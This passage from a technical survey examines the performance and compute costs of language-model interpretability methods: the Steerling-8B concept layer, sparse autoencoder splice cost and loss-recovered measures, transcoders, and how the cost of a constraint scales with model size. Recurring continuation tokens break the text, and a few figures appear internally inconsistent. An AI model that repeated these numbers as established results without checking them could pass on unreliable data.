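It compares Steerling-8B with other companies' and laboratories' models instead. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks, before instruction tuning:

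| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the other six models' average of 57.8. By the study's estimate, each of those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B's score is respectable given how much less compute it used, but the models also differ in data, architecture and age. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scored about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B.

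Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Steerling-8B scored 44.4 on it, while LLaMA2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek scored 17.4. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B's average is 52.9, behind LLaMA2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before a second phase of training added more mathematics and code, so the choice of data had a large effect on the comparison.

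Training choices other than the concept layer may have lowered the model's scores. During pretraining, the masking schedule eventually hid most of each text, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second phase dropped that schedule and raised the score from 29.8 to 46.4. An unconstrained model trained the same way might also have lost accuracy, so the benchmark gap can't be attributed to the concept layer.

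The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. The tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26% below the 45.4 average of five similar models.

### What labelling the training text costs

The concept loss needs labels for the whole training corpus, and Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to produce them:

1. A language model with 24 billion parameters tagged 44 million chunks from a sample of 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags.
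2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded the incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates into the final library.
3. They trained a smaller model, built on an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, to recognise the concepts. It labelled about 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

The compute formula for Steerling-8B includes the transformer and the concept layer but not the labelling. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token once, so the third step took roughly 2 × 0.6 billion parameters × 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^21 operations, which is about 2.4% of Steerling-8B's training compute. The first step adds at least another 0.4%.

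Together, the labelling and the layer's own arithmetic take a modest share of the total compute, about 6%, so the compute-equivalent for Steerling-8B would be at most about 0.94 even if the layer did not raise the loss. The developers can also reuse the labels for other models. Labelling a token takes the same number of operations whatever the size of the model being trained, so its share is smaller for larger models. For the 10-million-parameter transformer in the scaling experiment, labelling a token takes nearly three times as many operations as training on it.

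The labels are only moderately accurate. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts matched held-out chunks, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means moderately present and 5 means central to the text. The concept names scored higher. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted a list of typical words. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

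### How the interpretability measures change with scale

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures across the models with the layer:

- Concept loss, the training loss described above, measures how well the model recognises the labelled concepts.
- Independence loss measures the correlation between the known and unknown parts.
- Concept contribution is the share of the logits that comes from the known and unknown parts together.
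- Concept alignment measures whether the tokens that a known concept promotes match its name, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5.

All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more tokens. The post suggests that a larger vector has more room for a big set of concepts, and that more data clarifies what each concept means. Therefore, no single split of compute between model size and data is best for all four measures.

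The researchers predicted Steerling-8B's results in two ways, first from compute alone and then from parameters and tokens separately:

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
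| Concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The independence loss was better than the first prediction but about 2.5 times as high as the second, although the study reports that it was better than predicted. The second prediction method fitted the small diffusion models better, explaining 94% of the variation in independence loss, compared with 75% for the first. Training choices can also shift the loss, which rose sharply late in Steerling-8B's pretraining and reached 2.863 after instruction tuning.

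The concept loss is hard to interpret because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk in its held-out test. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a concept loss of roughly 0.002, close to Steerling-8B's. The AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports on held-out text is better evidence that Steerling-8B recognises concepts.

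The alignment score may be higher than an independent rater would give, because the language model that rated how well the tokens matched the names also wrote the names.

All four measures require a concept layer, so they can't show how much more interpretable these models are than models without one. Among models with this design, larger ones generally scored better than smaller ones.

### How much the named concepts contribute

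A concept contribution of 0.876 might seem to mean that concepts with human names explain 88% of each prediction. But the measure adds the known and unknown parts together:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the size of that part's contribution to a logit. Neither the study nor the release announcement reports how much of the total comes from the known part.

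The training method suggests that the unknown part is important. All tokens in a chunk share the same labels, which can indicate that a passage is about publishing but not whether the next word is "the" or "a". The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to supply whatever the labels leave out, which includes nearly everything specific to a single word. In an experiment on the smaller models, compressing only the vectors of the unknown concepts lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, which is another hint that the unknown part is important.

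Cancellation can also inflate the measure. Suppose the known part adds 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 4 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 9/10, although the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2.

Some of the unknown concepts can be interpreted. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) names several after training by looking at the tokens they promote most, including concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, most unknown concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30 and most known ones about 0.35 to 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear. A name chosen after training is still an interpretation that needs testing, much like a label for a feature in a sparse autoencoder.

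A pseudonymous forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that training the layer to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't affect its decisions. This is mathematically possible because, if someone lowers a concept's weight and then recalculates the residual, the residual cancels out the change and every logit stays the same. The edit changes the logits only if the residual is held fixed.

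Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts' influence by steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the model's activations as it writes. They did this for 72 random concepts, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
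| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the second phase | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did, so their vectors do influence the output. But it also made the writing worse, and both of its combined scores in the table are lower than the prompt's. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength, which the study links to rarer concepts. The second phase included training the model to respond to steering. In a separate, shorter run, this training raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189, slightly above the 1.156 for prompting the pretrained model, and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

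### Sense vectors and prototypes

Madsen and colleagues describe two other designs that make a language model's output a sum of readable parts without using named concepts. Backpack language models give each token several sense vectors, which researchers can inspect for different meanings of a word. PRISM, whose authors include two members of the Guide Labs team, builds each prediction as a nonnegative mixture of a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

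Neither design needs a library of labelled concepts. This saves the work of labelling, but people then have to work out what the parts mean. Both designs have been tried only at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

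## The loss added by sparse autoencoder reconstructions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model and its training unchanged, unlike a concept bottleneck or a concept layer. It affects the loss only when its reconstructions replace the model's activations, and how much the loss rises indicates how much the SAE's features leave out.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE processes each activation vector in three steps:

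1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant.
2. A selection rule keeps a few of the scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, which is a vector as long as the original one, and adds up the results.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (2, 1.8). If the encoder uses these directions as weights, the scores are 2, 1.8 and 2.7. Keeping only the highest score gives the reconstruction (1.9, 1.9), which has a squared error of 0.02.

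The selection rule determines what training has to minimise:

- ReLU autoencoders set negative scores to zero. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the remaining scores, which is an L1 penalty.
- TopK autoencoders keep the k highest scores, so the squared error is the whole loss.
- JumpReLU autoencoders keep every score above a threshold, which they learn separately for each feature. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the number of active features, and that number can differ from token to token.

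The L1 penalty shrinks large scores, and it also has a loophole, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every score halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers often fix the length of every direction at 1.

These training losses do not involve the language model's predictions. They penalize two reconstruction errors of the same size equally, even if one barely affects those predictions and the other changes the predicted next word.

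### What splicing measures

To find out how much the errors matter, researchers splice the SAE into the running model. They run the model as usual up to the chosen layer, replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on that. The splice cost is the resulting rise in loss:

splice cost = CE_recon − CE_clean

CE is cross-entropy, the loss used throughout, measured in nats. CE_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, and CE_recon is the loss with the reconstruction in place.

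Someone who only wants to see which features are active doesn't need to splice anything. Even changing a feature need not involve the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, edited features like this:

new activation = old activation + Σ (new score − old score) × direction

Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the activation. If no score changes, neither does the output.

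For most uses, then, the loss added by the splice measures how incomplete the explanation is, and users don't experience it. If the splice adds 0.1 nats per token, the active features omit information that would have lowered the loss by that amount. Users would experience the added loss if a developer ran the spliced model itself, for example to guarantee that nothing outside the listed features could influence an answer at that layer.

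Running the spliced model would also take extra computation, because the encoder has to score every feature. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 entries, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 59 million multiplications per token, less than 1% of the roughly 9 billion the model performs. A dictionary of a million features for a single layer needs about 3.8 billion, roughly 40% of the model's total.

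### Loss recovered and its flaw

Many papers report a percentage instead of the splice cost. The usual definition, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it, is:

loss recovered = (CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE_zero is the loss when every entry of the activation vector is set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction works as well as the original vector, 0 means it works no better than zeros, and a negative score means it works worse than zeros.

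Suppose that a model's loss is 2.7 nats with its original activations, 2.8 with the SAE's reconstructions and 12 with the activations zeroed. The loss recovered is (12 − 2.8)/(12 − 2.7), or 98.9%. Despite this high score, the SAE adds 0.1 nats of loss, and a developer may need a great deal of compute to lower a good model's loss by that much. A much worse SAE that added 0.5 nats would still score 94.6%.

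The score is high because the baseline is bad. Zeroing the residual stream removes almost everything the earlier layers have computed. A loss of 12 nats is worse than the 11.5 nats from guessing uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The score also can't be compared between parts of a model. Zeroing the output of one MLP layer raises the loss much less than zeroing the whole residual stream, because the rest of the stream remains. If it raised the loss only from 2.7 to 3.0, an SAE that added the same 0.1 nats of loss when spliced in would have a loss recovered of 67%.

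### The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4

The best-known example of this flaw is from 2024. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. The loss recovered was 98.2%, but with the reconstructions substituted in, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

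On the Chinchilla fit, the splice therefore raised the reducible loss by a little over 40%. This is consistent with the missing 1.8%. If zeroing the activations added about 10 nats, 1.8% of that would be 0.18 nats, which is a lot for a model with little reducible loss left.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for the reconstruction error. They divided the squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 means that the SAE explains nothing. For a dictionary of n features with k active at once, the fit is:

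error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is a floor that a larger dictionary cannot lower. The formula gives these values:

| Active features, k | Error with 131,000 features | Error with 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
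| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times as large removes less than a third of the error in either row, and most of the remaining error is then the floor, which a larger dictionary can't remove. Allowing more active features lowers both terms but gives a person more features to read for every token.

When the number of active features (k) was fixed, the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions followed a power law in the reconstruction error, so larger dictionaries lowered both. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with 32 active features.

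A lower error doesn't always mean a better explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by having a separate feature for each possible activation. Splicing in its reconstructions would add no loss, even though the dictionary would explain nothing.

### Nine models with the same recipe

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan published a comparison of nine models from five families. For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream after the middle layer. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activation vector has entries, so sizes ranged from 2,048 features for the smallest model to 16,384 for the largest dictionaries. At most 64 features could be active at once. They trained on 5 million tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

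They also tested a fix for massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. These values are so large that most of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The fix, called a bypass, removes the component along that direction before the activation enters the SAE and adds it back unchanged afterwards.

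The third column below gives the share of the remaining variance, outside that direction, that the standard SAE failed to explain. Losses and costs are in nats:

| Model | Clean loss | Unexplained variance outside the main direction | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 3.958 | 14% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 11% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 15% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
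| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 23% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 28% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 26% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 33% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 21% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 22% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Splicing in SAE reconstructions adds about 0.08 to 0.24 nats of loss, with no steady trend in model size. In the Pythia family, the added loss falls from 70 million parameters to 1.4 billion, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and vector length, and their SAEs have the same dictionary size and sparsity. Yet the added loss for Pythia-6.9B is 2.7 times that for Llama-3.1-8B, so something other than size has a large effect.

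Across models, the share of variance that a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained does not predict how much loss its reconstructions add when spliced in. Pythia-70M has the smallest unexplained share but the second-largest added loss. This supports the advice in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* to treat reconstruction error and the model's loss as separate results.

The added losses come from one SAE per model and about 18,000 predictions each, so the small differences in the table may be noise. The larger dictionaries may also have had too little data. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, or about 16 passes over the same 5 million. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 2026) found that a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Llama-3.1-8B kept improving until it was trained on at least 8 million different activations,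 in training runs of 128 million tokens. Their SAEs had 32 active features and these had 64, so the threshold may not apply exactly. Still, more varied data would probably have lowered some of the added losses in the table.

### Why the bypass helped Qwen most

The bypass cut the loss added by splicing in the SAE by 44% in Qwen, but by no more than 11% in any other model. The difference comes from how many of its 64 features a standard SAE uses to reconstruct the main direction. On tokens with massive activations, it uses almost all of them. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, these are less than 3% of tokens, and on ordinary tokens the SAE uses only one to three features for that direction. In Qwen, it uses about 27 even on ordinary tokens, which leaves far fewer to describe everything else.

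The bypass carries one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan checked whether this explained the improvement. They reduced the sparse features to 63, bringing the total back to 64, and 99.4% of the reconstruction gain remained for Qwen.

Massive activations also make the usual measure of reconstruction quality misleading. If w is the share of variance along the main direction, then:

total unexplained share = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

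The SAEs reconstructed the main direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the unexplained variance lies outside it. For Qwen, the share of variance outside that direction, 1 − w, is about 0.0011, so leaving 33% of it unexplained leaves only 0.04% of the total unexplained. An SAE that explains 99.96% of the variance can therefore miss a third of the variance outside one direction. The problem does show up in the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions, because the model's predictions also depend on the rest of the vector.

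### How the cost varies within a model

Google DeepMind has released two large collections of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have about 16,000 to 1 million features and were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active features per token.

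Both collections have separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The share of unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites, but splicing in the reconstructions consistently added the most loss at the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because one layer's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in the total, while an error in the residual stream itself affects everything that later layers receive.

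*Gemma Scope 2* shows that wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the loss added by the reconstructions for Gemma 3 1B, without much effect on how interpretable the features were. The interpretability scores came from a language model that wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which passages would activate the feature. The paper plots this trade-off only for the 1B model, so it doesn't show whether the added loss rises or falls with model size, even though the collection covers a hundredfold range of sizes.

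Results from another model family differ. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attention SAEs preserved the model's performance less well than those for the residual stream and the MLP. The attention sites differ slightly between the studies, because He and colleagues took the attention output after its final linear step and the Gemma collections took it before. For the residual stream and the MLP, performance also varied with depth: it was good in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), and better again later. The loss added by splicing in an SAE at one layer may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the model.

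The added loss also depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was lowest on mathematics problems and highest on a multilingual record of European Parliament debates. They suspect the SAEs did badly on the debates because their training text was mostly English.

### Error that persists as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues had not been sure that the GPT-4 scaling law should have a floor, and were surprised to find one. They suggested that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary of features can barely compress.

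Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose another explanation: activations lie on curved surfaces, which are hard to reconstruct. Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has eight features spaced evenly around it, only one of which may be active. A point halfway between two features is 22.5 degrees from each, so its squared error is about 0.15. With 16 features, the error falls to about 0.04.

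A circle has only one dimension, so adding a few features quickly shrinks the gaps between them. On a surface with m dimensions, the spacing between n features shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m), and the squared error as n^(−2/m). Doubling the dictionary cuts the squared error by three quarters when m is 1, but by only about 13% when m is 10. Real SAEs have more than one active feature at a time, so this is only a rough picture.

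Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Larger dictionaries helped least in the layers whose activations were most curved. This relationship predicted the results for held-out groups of layers better than depth alone did. The researchers could estimate a floor at only six layers, and within each model it was higher where the activations were more curved and had more dimensions.

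In real models, curvature and dimension rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces to vary them separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. These experiments suggest that the remaining error shrinks very slowly over the sizes researchers can train, but they don't prove that it would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

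Koriagin and colleagues found a similar limit for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With 32 active features, their largest dictionary explained 72% of the variance, and their fitted curve levels off at 76%. A JumpReLU version with about 100 active features reached 76% with a dictionary a quarter as large. At this layer, using more active features reduced the error more effectively than enlarging the dictionary.

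The remaining error can raise the loss more than its size suggests. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. SAE errors must therefore fall disproportionately in directions that the model uses, which makes the added loss hard to predict from the squared error.

### Training on the model's predictions

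End-to-end training deals with this problem directly by running the rest of the language model during training and penalising changes in its predictions. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs, as a short fine-tuning stage after ordinary training. They minimised:

loss = (MSE + α · β · KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the squared reconstruction error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the spliced model's next-token probabilities are from the original's. The factor α, recalculated during training as MSE divided by KL, puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets their relative weight. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 weights the two terms equally.

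The extra term makes the SAE prioritize reducing errors that affect predictions. It also increases the computation needed for each training step, because gradients have to pass through the later layers of the language model.

Because this training teaches the SAE to produce the right predictions, its reconstructions could add little loss even where they differ from the original activations. Reconstruction error remains a useful check for such differences, which is presumably one reason to keep it in the training loss.

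### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer's computation, predicting the layer's output from its input with a dictionary of sparse features instead of neurons. When the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is linear, which makes it much easier to trace a chain of features through several layers.

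It is unsettled whether transcoders add more loss than SAEs. A transcoder should have the harder task, because it has to predict a layer's output from its input, while an SAE only has to copy the output. On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP output with the same number of active features. Dunefsky and others had earlier found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the disagreement, including the different MLP design in Gemma 2, differences in training and a possible error in either team's code.

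McDougall and colleagues improved transcoders by adding a skip connection, a linear map from the layer's input to its output. The map handles the linear part of the MLP, so the sparse features only have to represent the rest. This lowered the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. But the map is dense, and whatever passes through it doesn't appear in the list of features. Comparing a skip transcoder with a plain one on splice cost alone would miss that difference.

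### Replacing many layers at once

Explaining a whole model with sparse autoencoders means replacing the activations at every layer with reconstructions. The two Gemma Scope papers cover every layer, but they report the added loss for only one site at a time. Replacing activations at many sites at once could add much more loss.

If an SAE at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers added as much loss as the one at the middle layer, 0.089 nats, and these increases summed, the total added loss would be 2.3 nats, on top of a clean loss of 3.1. The true total could be lower, because a later SAE can't lose information that an earlier one has already dropped. It could also be higher, because every SAE after the first receives activations distorted by earlier SAEs but was trained only on undistorted ones.

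For SAEs or transcoders on MLP outputs, the total error depends on the directions of the errors from each layer. Suppose each of 26 layers adds an error one-tenth as long as the residual stream. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, and the total error is about half as long as the stream. If they all point in the same direction, it is 2.6 times as long as the stream.

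Cross-layer transcoders learn features for all layers together. Each feature reads the input of one MLP layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through many layers then needs only one dictionary entry. In *Gemma Scope 2*, these transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influences on a prediction.

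Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because the decoder needs separate weights for every pair of layers. A model with 26 layers has 351 such pairs, and the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the depth. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive features, so that computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and started from the weights of single-layer dictionaries to save time. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models.

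### The compute and storage for training dictionaries

Training a single SAE takes very little compute compared with training the model it is applied to. An SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B has about 0.94 billion weights. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^19 operations, at six operations per weight per token. Google trained the model on about 8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.4 × 10^23 operations, so the SAE adds about 0.01%.

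Lieberum and colleagues built a complete collection of SAEs, which took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. They released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting the different levels of sparsity at each site. The compute came to at least 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 13% of what it took to train Gemma 2 2B and 9B together. Unlike a constraint built into training, this extra compute is optional, and a developer can limit it by choosing fewer layers.

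Training compute rises faster than dictionary size. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grew as n^0.65, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and twice the arithmetic per token, or roughly three times the compute. Some of that compute can be wasted on features that die during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in tests, but improvements to the method reduced the share to 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary.

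Storage can be a bigger obstacle. Each training activation is a long vector, and researchers usually want to train several SAEs on the same activations. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one site in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes (TiB), and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20,000 TiB in total. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model.

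Koriagin and colleagues showed that much smaller stores can suffice if training goes over the same activations repeatedly. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.28 billion activations from one layer take up 9.54 TiB. They defined an adequate store as one that brought the explained variance within half a percentage point of the best result:

| Features in the dictionary | Different activations needed | Storage | Passes over the data |
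|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 0.15 TiB | 64 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 |

The SAE still trains on 1.28 billion activations in total, so training it takes as much compute as before. The saving is in storage and in running the language model.

Training repeatedly on the same stored activations can't teach an autoencoder a feature that never appears in them. If each token independently has a one in 10 million chance of containing a feature, a store of 20 million activations has about a 14% chance of containing no examples of it. Explained variance would hardly change if the autoencoder missed such a rare feature, because the feature contributes almost nothing to the average. The loss added by splicing in reconstructions is also averaged over tokens, so it could fail to reflect the missing feature too.

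## Whether the cost shrinks or grows with model size

Most measurements of how much interpretability constraints reduce performance come from models much smaller than those developers now deploy. How well these measurements predict the reduction in a large model depends on how it changes as compute grows.

### Three ways the cost can scale

Let m be the compute that a constrained model uses, divided by the compute an unconstrained model would need to reach the same loss. It equals 1/f, where f is the compute-equivalent. As compute C grows, m can behave in three ways:

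- With a fixed overhead, the constraint adds work that grows more slowly than the model does, so m falls towards 1. The arithmetic of the Guide Labs concept layer fits this description. Madsen and colleagues expect the layer to make up less than 1% of the parameters of a frontier model.
- With a constant multiplier, m is the same at every scale. If m is 1.3, the constrained model always needs 30% more compute.
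- With a worse exponent, the constrained model's reducible loss falls as C^(−b) while the baseline's falls as C^(−a), and b is smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal shows that m grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/a), without limit. If b is 10% smaller than a, m rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, and fourfold over a millionfold increase.

A raised floor, such as the one caused by an incomplete list of concepts, is worse than any of these.

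One constraint can also follow two patterns at once. As models grow, the concept layer takes up a smaller share of the total computation, but its effect on what the model learns could follow any of the three patterns.

### Why three or four sizes rarely settle the question

A researcher can in principle identify the pattern by training both kinds of model at several compute budgets and plotting log m against log C. The line slopes down for a fixed overhead, stays flat for a constant multiplier, and slopes up for a worse exponent. But the three lines are hard to tell apart over the range of budgets that most studies cover.

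Suppose m is 1.3 at about 3 × 10^19 operations. It could then change with scale in one of three ways: the extra 30% could shrink by a third with each tenfold increase in compute, it could stay at 30%, or the constrained model's exponent could be 5% worse. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent and assumes that the baseline has a reducible loss of 1.2 nats at 10^19 operations:

| Pattern | Gap at 10^19 | Gap at 3 × 10^19 | Gap at 10^20 | m at 10^25 |
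|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking overhead | 0.059 nats | 0.041 | 0.029 | 1.03 |
| Constant multiplier | 0.049 nats | 0.041 | 0.035 | 1.3 |
| Worse exponent | 0.038 nats | 0.041 | 0.042 | 2.4 |

The SoLU models typically differed from their baselines by about 0.01 nats, which their developers thought was mostly noise. If each gap in the table has a standard error of 0.01 nats, the change in the gap from the first budget to the last has a standard error of 0.014 nats. The change under the constant multiplier differs from the change under each of the other two patterns by only slightly more than 0.014 nats. Yet at 10^25 operations, the three patterns imply 3%, 30% and about 140% more compute.

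Adding a fourth budget within the same range would reduce the uncertainty in the slope by only about 5%. Spreading three budgets over a thousandfold range instead of a tenfold one would reduce it by two thirds.

The overhead of removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 does not fall steadily with model size. On the Chinchilla fit, the loss gaps for the four models, from smallest to largest, are equivalent to losing about 27%, 14%, 9% and 18% of their compute. The three smallest models alone would have misleadingly suggested that the overhead shrinks with size.

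Imprecise compute budgets add further error. Madsen and colleagues let each run's compute differ from its target by up to 15%. With a reducible loss of 1 nat, 15% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, half of the middle gap in the table. They also found that estimating final losses with less compute, by not completing the learning-rate schedule for every run, gave inconsistent results across model families and sizes, and this inconsistency could create a false trend.

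Researchers can count the constraint's extra operations directly, without training any models, so they need to estimate only its effect on the loss. Repeated runs at each budget would reduce the noise, and a larger matched pair held out of the fit would test whether the trend continues.

### The trend for each kind of constraint

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built sparse coding into every layer of a transformer called CRATE and compared it with GPT-2 at five sizes. Each layer replaces the usual MLP with two steps of an algorithm that searches for a sparse, nonnegative combination of learned directions to reproduce the token's vector. CRATE's loss was close to GPT-2's but somewhat higher at every size. The two largest CRATE models had about two thirds as many parameters as the corresponding GPT-2 models, so part of the gap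 may come from their smaller size.

The last column of the table below rates the evidence about the trend, not about the cost at any one size.

| Constraint | Sizes tested | Unit | Trend as size grows | Evidence for the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU without extra LayerNorm | Preliminary runs | Effective size multiplier | Cost grows | Weak |
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | 10 million to 50 billion parameters | Effective size multiplier | Flat, near 1 | Strong, but the network partly gets around the constraint |
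| Sparsely gated linear neurons | Up to 4 billion parameters | Loss at equal compute | Better than dense layers at all four budgets | Moderate, at small budgets only |
| MoE-X | 180 and 555 million active parameters | Nats, against a standard mixture of experts | Slightly worse, then about level | Weak: two sizes |
| CRATE | 7 to 81 million parameters | Nats | Somewhat worse throughout | Weak: unequal parameter counts |
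| Nonnegative weights | Small image classifiers | Accuracy points | Unknown | None |
| Weight sparsity | 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights | Loss against circuit size | Trade-off improves with total size | Moderate, for tiny models only |
| Concept bottlenecks in classifiers | Usually one size per task | Accuracy points | Unknown | None |
| B-cos conversion | Twelve image classifiers | Accuracy points | No clear trend | Weak: training recipes differ |
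| LayerNorm removal | 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | Nats | Falls, then rises | Weak: four sizes |
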